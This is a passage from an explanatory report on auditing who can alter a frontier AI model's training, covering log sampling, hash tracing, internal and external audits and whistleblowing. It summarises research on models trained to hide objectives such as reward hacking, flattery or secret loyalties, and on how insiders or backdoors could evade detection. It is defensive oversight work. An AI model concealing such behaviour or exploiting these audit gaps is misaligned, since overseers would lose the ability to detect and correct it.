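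7. **Report exceptions** (reconstruction, using a format proposed for AI companies). In the sample report by Gomez and colleagues, each finding has a risk rating, an impact, a recommendation, a response from management and a named owner. An entry here might read: "High risk. For five months, 23 people could edit reward code against policy. No logged edit by any of them. Remove access and review monthly." The auditor should also list what she could not examine.

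An exception does not prove wrongdoing. In the log, an engineer who repaired a dangerous fault at night and filed the paperwork late can look the same as one who made a change and hoped nobody would notice. Sometimes the evidence that would distinguish them no longer exists. In the sample finding, the company had deleted key data on its normal schedule before anybody investigated. A company should therefore keep training records at least as long as any model built on them is in use.

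Only the fifth step requires much knowledge of machine learning. Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary IT and security auditing skills to transfer well to checks on access and logging, so a company could probably begin this kind of audit with people it can hire today. They also expect the findings from these checks to go out of date more slowly than findings about a model's behaviour.

### Finding 5 changes among 2,000

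Suppose the log for the period contains 2,000 changes, of which 5 are unauthorized. These numbers are invented. The auditor checks changes by hand and does not have time for all of them, so she draws a random sample of n. Her chance of drawing at least one of the five is:

`P = 1 - C(1995, n) / C(2000, n)`

`C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every sample she could draw, and the top counts the samples drawn only from the 1,995 authorized changes. The fraction is therefore her chance of missing all five unauthorized changes, and subtracting it from 1 gives her chance of drawing at least one.

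| Changes sampled | Chance of drawing at least one, if 5 are unauthorized | Chance if only 1 is unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 5% |
| 200 | 41% | 10% |
| 500 | 76% | 25% |
| 900 | 95% | 45% |

If she samples 100 changes, she will miss all five more than three times out of four. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, she has to check about 900 changes, nearly half the log. Sampling works well for estimating how common an error is, but badly for finding a rare one. Somebody who wants to tamper with a model may need only one change, and she would miss it more often than not even if she checked 900.

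The table also assumes that the auditor recognizes every unauthorized change she draws. If she recognizes only half of them, perhaps because the descriptions are misleading, her chance of finding one with a sample of 900 falls from 95% to about 72%.

The auditor can improve her odds of catching an unauthorized change by sampling more heavily where tampering would do the most harm. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 changes affect post-training data or reward code, and all five unauthorized changes are among them. A sample of 100 drawn from those 300 has an 87% chance of including at least one of the five. But an insider who knew that rule would make his change among the other 1,700, so she should still sample some of those.

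A better solution is a program that matches every change to its approval. Suppose two of the five changes have no approval, one was approved by the engineer who requested it, one was approved only after the run, and one used different data from what the reviewer saw. The program can find all five problems by comparing names, dates and hashes, and can check 2,000 changes in seconds. It will also flag honest mistakes, such as a mistyped request number, which somebody has to sort out by hand.

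Sampling is still useful. The auditor can use her 100 manual checks on the changes that passed, to judge whether their approved descriptions were true. A program that compares hashes can confirm that an engineer trained on the approved file, but it can't determine his reasons for doing so.

### Changes that nobody logged

Suppose somebody made a 2,001st change that never entered the log. Automatic matching and checking all 2,000 entries by hand will miss it, because both start from the log. To find it, the auditor has to start from other evidence and check whether the log accounts for that evidence.

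The released weights are the best place for an auditor to start. She computes their hash and looks for the logged run that produced them. That run's record should give the hash of the weights it started from, which should match the hash of an earlier run's output. She repeats this check back to the start of pretraining. If somebody fine-tuned the model between two logged runs without recording it, she will find that the second run started from weights the first did not produce.

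This check covers the gaps between training runs, but not what happens during a run. An intruder who controls the training program can make it train on extra examples but record only the approved dataset, and every hash will still match. Banerjee and Aarne point out that integrity is much harder to verify during training than afterwards, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

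Bills for computing time are a cruder check. An auditor could use them to find a large secret training run, but they would rarely reveal a small one. Suppose the company's processors ran for 50 million hours in the period and the log accounts for 99.8% of them, leaving 100,000 hours unexplained. Crashed jobs and rounding might explain the whole gap, but a small fine-tuning run could take less than 100 hours and go unnoticed within it.

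### Testing the finished model

An auditor can also look for an unlogged change in the model itself, because a change that matters alters what the model does under some conditions. In the simplest tests, called black-box tests, the auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers. In white-box tests, she also examines the weights or the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. An auditor may have access to the training data with or without access to the weights.

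Researchers study these methods with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from the reward signal in ways the developer did not want. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues attribute the result to access, because a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

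The result supports giving auditors more than chat access, but the test involved only four teams and one model. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, since the successful team had both. The same people cannot repeat the exercise, because they already know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided that last problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit it. The behaviours included flattery, a bias against AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour after each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

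The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the most effective tool. That tool, a black-box method, used a second model to write many varied openings and had the model under test continue them as plain text, outside the chat format. No tool for reading or altering activations did as well, although some helped with particular models.

Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation. An auditor does not know which of these groups a real model resembles.

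Some models showed hidden favouritism by giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treating everybody else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through conversation, and none of the white-box tools helped. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of many conversations. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a lead. The agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models the researchers highlight.

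Several differences between the two studies may explain why they seem to disagree about whether access to a model's internals helps. The successful team in the 2025 game had training data, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not give their agent. Their agent also often failed to use good evidence. With one model, a white-box tool picked out features related to the format of programming problems, a strong clue to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A skilled person might have done better.

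Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access depends on what the auditor is looking for. In one experiment, they tried to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a question or substituted its answer to a different question. Any auditor who sees a model only through the company's own interface faces this risk. Access to the model's internals was decisive, but the experiment used small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to large language models. In another experiment, on detecting lies by four language models, a little internal access helped a lot, but further access did not always help when the lies were of a kind the detector had not been trained on.

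A clean result from these tests should offer little reassurance. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and her test would find it 35.5% of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to 6.7%. With a test that would find it 58% of the time, the chance falls to 4.5%. Even these figures overstate the drop, because the agent in *AuditBench* knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. More generally, Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model.

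### Using records and tests together

Suppose testers discover that a released model steers nurses towards one manufacturer's drugs. No entry in the log describes this behaviour, and the testers do not know who caused it or whether it was deliberate. The auditor can use the records to find out.

The auditor runs the same test on earlier checkpoints. If the company saved one after each of 64 training runs, she tests the middle one first. If it shows the bias, she searches the earlier half, and otherwise the later half. By continuing to halve the range, she can find the run where the bias first appeared in six tests, provided that the bias persisted from then on. She then checks the log for which account launched that run, what data it used and who approved it. If the approved data contain nothing about the manufacturer, she has good reason to suspect that somebody trained the model on other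 data.

A behaviour can be planted in an earlier training run than the one where it first appears, as Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor showed, so the auditor should also check earlier runs. If she has the training data, she can search it for examples that might have caused the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne list this kind of search as an open problem, though they expect it to be easier than searching for every kind of poisoned data.

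An auditor can also use records to decide what to test. A model can misbehave in far more ways than anyone has time to try, but if a log entry shows that an engineer changed the reward code for questions about elections, the auditor can start with those questions. Such leads matter because black-box tests can miss a narrow secret loyalty when the auditor does not know whom the model favours, as Lamerton and Roger found.

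Auditors can also use weights from before and after a logged change. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues (2025), who had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. An auditor could use this method to check an approval. If the approved request was about drug doses but the comparison suggests the training was about politics, the description was probably false or incomplete. The method may work less well on broad changes, since the kind of narrow fine-tuning studied seems to leave unusually clear traces.

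A change would get past both kinds of check if the log described it falsely and the resulting behaviour appeared only in situations that nobody tests. The auditor would probably have to hear about it from somebody involved. That is a reason to interview the people behind a sample of changes, without their managers in the room, even when the paperwork is complete.

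## Internal audit teams that report to the board

A company could have one of its own employees audit its training logs. She would already have a login and know which engineers to ask. But if she worked for the executive in charge of training, she would have to report his failures to him. Companies in many industries avoid this by putting auditors in a separate internal audit team whose head reports to the board of directors.

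### The three lines model

AI companies already have security, compliance and safety teams that look for problems. The usual case for adding an internal audit team comes from the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association. The first line does the work and manages its risks. The second line advises the first, monitors it and challenges its decisions. The third line, internal audit, runs neither the work nor the controls and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. At an AI company, according to *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), the first line is the department that develops and operates the AI system, and the second is the risk management department.

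The engineer who wanted to fine-tune a model on 4,000 conversations about drug doses is in the first line, along with the colleague who approves her request and the administrator who runs the permission system. A compliance officer who writes the approval rules and watches for breaches is in the second line. An internal auditor checks whether the colleague read the examples before approving them, and whether the compliance officer would have noticed if he had not. A safety team might find a backdoor that the auditor would miss, but it is badly placed to audit the controls on training if its members train models.

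These lines can be hard to separate. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves some training and release decisions and also oversees the company's compliance with its safety policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025) could not tell whether this role belonged in the first line or the second.

### The proposal for AI companies

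Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He then argued in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should each set up an internal audit team. He found no public sign that any of them had one, although such teams are common at large listed companies and EU law requires banks to have them. He cited a survey in which 86% of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed with the idea.

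His main argument was that directors may not hear bad news, because many of them work part-time and learn about the company from its executives. A chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. For example, executives might assure directors that every change to a model's training needs two approvals, and the auditor could add that managers had waived the rule 60 times that year.

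Schuett suggested starting with a head of audit and two full-time auditors, then growing to three to five auditors over two years. One assignment might occupy two of them for two to four weeks. The methods he listed include asking an engineer to break a policy to see whether anyone catches the violation.

A team that small could not check many changes by hand. Two people working for four weeks have about 320 hours. If each change takes an hour, they can check 320 of the 2,000 changes in the earlier example, which gives them a 58% chance of drawing at least one of the five unauthorized ones. They would need the matching program to check the rest.

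### Four design choices

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues set out a company's options for an internal audit team that reports to the board, covering what the team should audit, who should staff it, how often it should audit and what it should be allowed to see.

An internal audit team can examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and delay releases the most. System audits test whether controls work in daily operation, but cannot show how dangerous the model is. Governance audits are the cheapest, but a well-run committee may still oversee controls that do not work. Combining all three gives the best coverage at the highest total cost.

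Training access falls mainly under a systems audit, which covers permissions, approvals and logs. The auditor also has to examine governance to learn who can overrule the refusal of a request, and the model to confirm that the company released the weights it approved.

The team's yearly plan determines whether any of this happens. The head of audit draws up the plan from a list of the company's risks, and the board approves it. In the sample list that Gomez and colleagues provide, theft of weights by a state is rated highest, at 15, and insiders' misuse of an unreleased model is rated 8. Tampering with training does not appear. The list is only an illustration, but a plan based on a real list with the same gap would leave out training access. A board concerned about tampering should insist on a separate entry for it.

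**Staffing.** A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or keep a small team that brings in outside specialists. Employees know the systems and can follow up on a repair for months, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may also want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can call on specialists. The arrangement can change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

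In an audit of training access, employees could examine the logs and reward code on the company's own network while specialists tested the model for backdoors. An engineer who helped build the approval system should not audit it until some time has passed. Gomez and colleagues cite an example of shared work in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions. An auditor of training access who worked that way would learn what staff believed the log contained, but might never read the log itself. The company should therefore also let the specialists see the evidence for themselves.

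**Frequency.** Internal auditors usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but AI companies change faster than that. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. But more frequent audits take up engineers' time. Gomez and colleagues recommend annual audits as a baseline, extra ones after serious incidents or for the riskiest areas, and quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Automated checks can run continuously alongside these.

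A program can continuously match training changes to approvals, while auditors review the permission rules once a year and investigate immediately if a checkpoint appears that no logged run produced. Someone also has to audit the program, because an insider who can edit it can hide their own unapproved changes.

**Access to information.** Professional standards expect internal auditors to see everything they need. At an AI company that could include weights and security details that would be dangerous if they leaked. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four types, which an audit of training access would use as follows:

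| Type | Examples | What the auditor cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, policies, board minutes | Who had the authority to approve a change |
| Procedural | Approval procedures, design of the log | Whether the rules would catch a bad change if staff followed them |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the rules or work around them |
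| Technical | Logs, permission settings, data, code, weights | Whether the systems enforce the rules |

The most sensitive material can stay in a "clean room", a set of isolated computers that record what the auditor does and prevent her from copying anything out. If the company still refuses her technical access, she should give only "limited assurance", auditors' term for a weaker conclusion, and explain why.

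Auditors of training access do not need some of the most dangerous permissions. They need a hash of the model's weights but not a copy, and they should have read-only access to training data and code. Otherwise the audit team becomes another group that could tamper with the model.

### What makes the team independent

An internal audit team can only report problems to the board; it cannot stop a training run itself. The board can give orders to the executives or replace them. The team's value therefore depends on whether its bad news reaches the directors without being softened or left out.

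If the chief executive appoints the head of audit, sets her bonus and can dismiss her, she has good reason to soften a report about him. The board should make all three decisions, normally through its audit committee. She should also meet the directors regularly without executives present, so that she can raise a problem without alerting the executives by requesting a special meeting.

Schuett proposes a written charter that sets out the team's duties, powers and reporting lines. A single audit can be narrow, but he advises against limiting what the team as a whole may examine. If a manager refuses to hand something over, the head of audit should be able to report the refusal to the board. Letting executives exclude confidential projects is the exception to watch for when auditing training access, because a leader could use such a project to hide a change to a model's training.

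A formally independent audit team can also gradually lose its independence. Schuett warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), a revision of his original paper for a journal, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors. For example, an auditor who hopes to move to the research team may not want to embarrass its director. In the original paper, he recommends that outsiders review the audit team every two or three years so that the board knows how far to trust it.

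Having internal auditors report to the board doesn't help much if the chief executive controls the board, because the directors then owe the chief executive their seats. A company could also send serious findings to a body that is somewhat independent of management, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but this only helps if that body is more independent than the board.

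### Does internal audit improve control?

The best argument for internal auditors is that they can see more than outside auditors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* points out that outsiders may lack context and that companies may not want to share secrets with them. It concludes that a company needs both kinds of auditor. Internal auditors also work all year, whereas an outside audit usually describes the company at one moment.

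Schuett doubts that many candidates know both auditing and AI, and suggests hiring auditors and AI specialists and training each group in the other's field. The shortage matters less for checks on permissions and logs. The team would also slow things down, and staff may resist it if they fear it will find flaws in their work.

Evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. The studies that Schuett lists link internal audit to stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance, and one found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. The fraud and security findings are the most relevant to training access because they also concern people who misuse permissions or get around controls. But most of these studies report associations, and a well-managed company might have both good auditors and little fraud without one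 causing the other. Schuett knew of no study of internal audit at an AI company, and in 2023 he called the benefits "somewhat speculative".

### Which companies have disclosed one?

Several leading AI companies have a general internal audit team, but none appears to have said whether that team examines training access. Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments to internal audit in twelve companies' safety frameworks, which describe how each company manages severe risks from its models. The table compares their findings with Schuett's survey of public information from 2023.

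| Company | General internal audit team in 2023 | Internal audit in its safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Says that internal audit applies to the framework, but not whether auditors test AI controls |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, at its parent company, Alphabet | Mentions governance reviews, but names no audit team |
| Meta | Yes | No commitment |
| Nvidia | Yes | No commitment |
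| OpenAI | None disclosed | No commitment |
| Anthropic | None disclosed | Describes internal compliance reviews, but no audit team |

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised independent internal audits of whether it follows its own policy, which is a narrower question than whether the policy works. xAI said it would regularly review its own compliance but did not say the reviewers would be independent.

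Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company with no written commitment might still have auditors. But the gap had not obviously closed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of nine AI companies, still urged Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit and Meta to find a way to audit its safety framework. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to make somebody responsible for this kind of assurance, but they can comply without an internal audit team.

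### Reporting a breach from inside

An engineer who learns that a colleague has falsified an approval needs a safe way to report it. The Future of Life Institute rated nine companies' reporting policies on 29 criteria. It used public documents and the companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The other five scored 1.0 or less, although the institute also gives a zero when it finds no information.

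The top four all protect employees who report breaches of the company's safety framework. A secret change to training might not count as a breach, because a framework may not include rules on who must approve such changes. The employee would then have to rely on the policy's wider coverage of illegal or unethical conduct, where OpenAI scored 10 and Anthropic 7.

Anthropic and OpenAI have different gaps in how they handle employee complaints. At Anthropic, an employee can stay anonymous while exchanging messages with investigators, who may need to ask, for example, which dataset the complaint is about. OpenAI scored zero on that measure. It scored 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while Anthropic scored zero. Stelling and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic had promised in its framework a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling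 Officer, but that would not cover every executive who might order an improper change.

Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for employees to report AI risks anonymously. All reports would eventually go to its governance team, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, so an engineer who suspected one of those two officers would need another way to report the concern. The institute also criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which may discourage employees from reporting despite the policy.

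A company can promise to protect whistleblowers but leave out most of the details. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for such a pledge, which included whistleblowers who go to government agencies. The Future of Life Institute, which asked how reporting would work in practice, gave xAI 1.0 out of 10.

Schuett proposes that internal auditors receive such reports, because they do not answer to management and can take a case to the board without revealing company secrets to outsiders. The auditors could also test the existing reporting channels, for instance by filing a report about a fictitious training change and seeing who responds.

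Little is known about how much employees use these channels. All nine companies scored zero for measuring results, such as how quickly they investigate, how many reports are anonymous and how often reporters suffer retaliation. The institute knew of no public whistleblowing or retaliation case at Anthropic since its summer 2025 edition. The company could be settling concerns internally, or employees could have no concerns or not trust the channel. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly figures on their reporting systems, and similar figures from Anthropic would help outsiders judge which explanation is right.

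## Confidential audits by outside organizations

An internal audit report goes to the board, so customers and regulators have to take the company's word for what the audit found. If the company published the evidence instead, it would show attackers how it filters its data. Listed companies have the same problem with their accounts, so they hire an outside auditor who reads the private records and gives a public opinion on them. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI companies to do the same for safety and security.

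### From evidence to an opinion

An invented opinion on training access might read:

> We tested the company's claim that, from 1 March to 30 September 2026, nobody could change the post-training data or reward code of Model M without a second authorized person's approval. We judged the claim against the company's change policy and written criteria that we agreed before starting. We read the permission settings on eleven systems, matched 2,000 logged changes to their approvals and interviewed 14 employees. We have moderate confidence that the claim is true, except that three administrators could approve their own requests until 9 June. We did not examine pretraining, and we relied on the company's list of its training systems.

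The auditor's opinion starts from a specific claim by the company. If the company had said only that its training was secure, the auditor would have had nothing definite to test. Brundage and colleagues think vague claims are one reason outsiders so seldom verify what companies say.

The auditor also needs a standard, because "approval" could mean that a colleague read the data or only clicked a button. Frontier AI has no generally accepted, detailed audit criteria. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions and criteria for passing before they see any results, as scientists do when they preregister a study. Otherwise the auditor or the company could adjust the standard to fit the findings.

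The auditor keeps her evidence confidential but records it in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could repeat the main steps of the audit. The company can correct factual errors in her draft. She records any other objections it makes and how she answered them.

Financial auditors use standard terms for their conclusions. A qualified opinion, like the one in the invented example, accepts the claim except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion rejects the accounts as a whole, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it. Otherwise the company might get a better result by withholding a log that reveals problems than by showing it.

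An opinion can also go out of date. The three administrators could get their old permissions back on 1 October, the day after the audited period ended. Brundage and colleagues want each opinion to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level of confidence when any of those conditions changes. For training access, they might include the approval rules and the list of systems that can alter a model.

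### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know what work supports a rating of "moderate confidence". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 to promote such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that AVERI plans pilot audits but that its main aim is not to be an auditor itself.

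| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, an organization chart, the company's written statements about training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Deliberate concealment, practice that differs from the documents |
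| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, decision records, interviews across several teams | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, breaches of policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, logs and records of computing use, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring, collusion among several parties, tampered hardware |
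| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

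They do not yet recommend the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, for anyone, because the methods are not ready. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They intended AAL-4 partly for checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and either of the higher levels several million dollars a year.

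### Testing "no one can change training alone"

Brundage and colleagues' descriptions imply a level for this claim, though they do not assign one. At AAL-1, an auditor would learn little more than that the company says the claim is true. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. That review relied mainly on Anthropic's answers.

At AAL-2, the auditor could give an opinion like the invented example after reading the permission settings on the systems she sampled and asking staff whether anyone worked around them. But a claim about "no one" covers every person, every AI agent and every route into training, including routes the company left off its list. To support that claim for the whole company, she would need at least AAL-3, where she can examine any system and compare the training log with records of computing use.

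AAL-3 would still leave two gaps. The auditor would look for hidden training runs above an agreed size, so they might miss a small fine-tuning run. They would also assume that the monitoring works as intended, which is a poor assumption if a suspected executive controls it. Anyone who suspects the company's leaders would therefore need AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide.

An auditor needs more access and time if the company may be deceiving her, because deception undermines sampling. Suppose somebody could change training through any of 20 systems, and one of them does not require a second approval. If the auditor picks 10 at random from a complete list, she has a 50% chance of including the weak one. If the company leaves that system off the list, she will miss it even if she examines all 19 of the others. As with an unlogged change, she then has to start from other evidence.

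A company can avoid much of this expense by making a narrower claim. For example, an auditor could test at AAL-2 whether the eleven listed systems enforce a second approval for changes to Model M. The result would be useful as long as the company does not advertise it as proof that no one can change the model's training alone.

### Compliance reviews and security certificates

A company can also commission a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether it follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. Under a framework that let a research director change reward code alone, the company could pass a compliance review even if the director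 had done so.

Homewood and colleagues describe how a reviewer can turn a framework into a list of controls and check each one. For example, OpenAI says it uses multi-party approval to protect unreleased weights. A reviewer might check that the system blocks copying of the weights until a second person approves, and that requesters cannot approve their own requests. But OpenAI's framework describes no procedure for approving changes to reward code, so a reviewer who worked only from the text would have no control of that kind to check.

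These reviews could vary widely in depth. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues outline, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads material such as public documents and organization charts, and the company announces that a review took place. Such a review would reveal almost nothing about training access. In the most thorough version, accountants and domain experts conduct a review each year that also covers internal procedures, staff practice and technical systems. Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

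Even a narrow review may improve behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and other work suggesting that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. For example, an engineer might reveal that a colleague falsified an approval. However, the evidence comes from other industries, and Homewood and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves.

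Ordinary security certificates are much more common. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and Anthropic is certified under it. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on the controls around a particular service. Both can cover who has access to a system and how the company approves changes to it, so they could in principle cover training.

Whether a certification covers a model's training depends on the audit's scope, which the company largely chooses. It could have its chat product certified and leave out the computers on which it trains models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may guard its public service well but leave its training systems exposed. Even when training is in scope, the auditor may confirm that somebody approved a new dataset without checking whether that person understood what the model would learn from it. A customer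 relying on a certificate should therefore read the scope statement and ask whether the company will share the detailed report.

### Letting the auditor in safely

Every outsider with a login gives attackers another target. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An AI company therefore has a reason to limit an auditor's access, but it could also use security as an excuse.

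The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on how to give third parties secure access to frontier AI models. Google supported the resulting paper, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Its framework adds a grey-box level between black-box and white-box access, at which an evaluator can see some of a model's internals or fine-tune it. It also rates how much each type of access would contribute to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks.

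Hurel and colleagues rate permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access, because someone misusing it could install a backdoor or remove safeguards. Permission to read the model's weights carries a high risk of theft. An auditor checking who can change a model's training usually needs neither type of access.

Training data is harder to avoid, because an auditor has to open some of it to check whether its approved description was true. It is rated as high risk both for helping a rival reproduce the model and for accidental exposure. The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They cover access for evaluating models, so they don't include approval records or permission settings, which an auditor of training access needs most.

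The framework matches each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Applied to this audit, they might work as follows:

- The auditor reads training data in a clean room, and sees only the datasets she has a stated reason to examine.
- She logs in with a hardware key, and her account expires automatically when the audit ends. Forgotten accounts worry Hurel and colleagues because an attacker could keep using one unnoticed.
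- Her contract requires her to report any breach and destroy whatever confidential material she holds.

Brundage and colleagues add that a company could split an audit among several people so that none of them sees everything, or give auditors monitored company laptops.

Some of these protections can also undermine the audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging an auditor's sessions, but if the head of training can read the log, he can see which datasets the auditor opened and prepare an explanation. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the company from observing or influencing the tests. As a compromise, internal audit could hold the log and keep it from the managers under examination.

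Auditors may eventually be able to search a company's training data without seeing it or revealing their tests to the company. They could do this with a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that runs an agreed program while hiding the data from whoever operates the machine. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this kind of arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

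### Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms in private. Philanthropists and the companies provide most of the funding. A contract can forbid payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator may still worry about not being hired again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

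She was speaking to Jefferson Public Radio for *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, which also reports a comparison between AI evaluators and credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could shop around for the agency that would give them the best rating. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool instead, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

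Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk they cover, though they may care less about a secret loyalty that never leads to a claim. There is little evidence about which payment model works best, so Brundage and colleagues do not choose one. They do say that at AAL-3 the audited company must not fund the audit.

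The company would still control access if someone else paid the auditor. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, according to NPR. But it discloses that it uses companies' products without paying for all the computing power, and that this and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with AI company employees, and it rents space in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

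AVERI says that no donor provides most of its funding. Its supporters include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work.

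People also move between AI companies and the organizations that audit them. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period before someone who leaves an AI company can audit it, and before an auditor can join a company they audited. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit. Strict rules could exclude many of the few qualified people, so the researchers would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor without such ties.

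The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND and AVERI, wrote AEF-1, the first shared standard for evaluators. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Missing a pending job offer seems especially serious in a confidential audit, because an auditor who expects to join the company could drop a finding without any outsider knowing it existed.

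### Auditing the auditors

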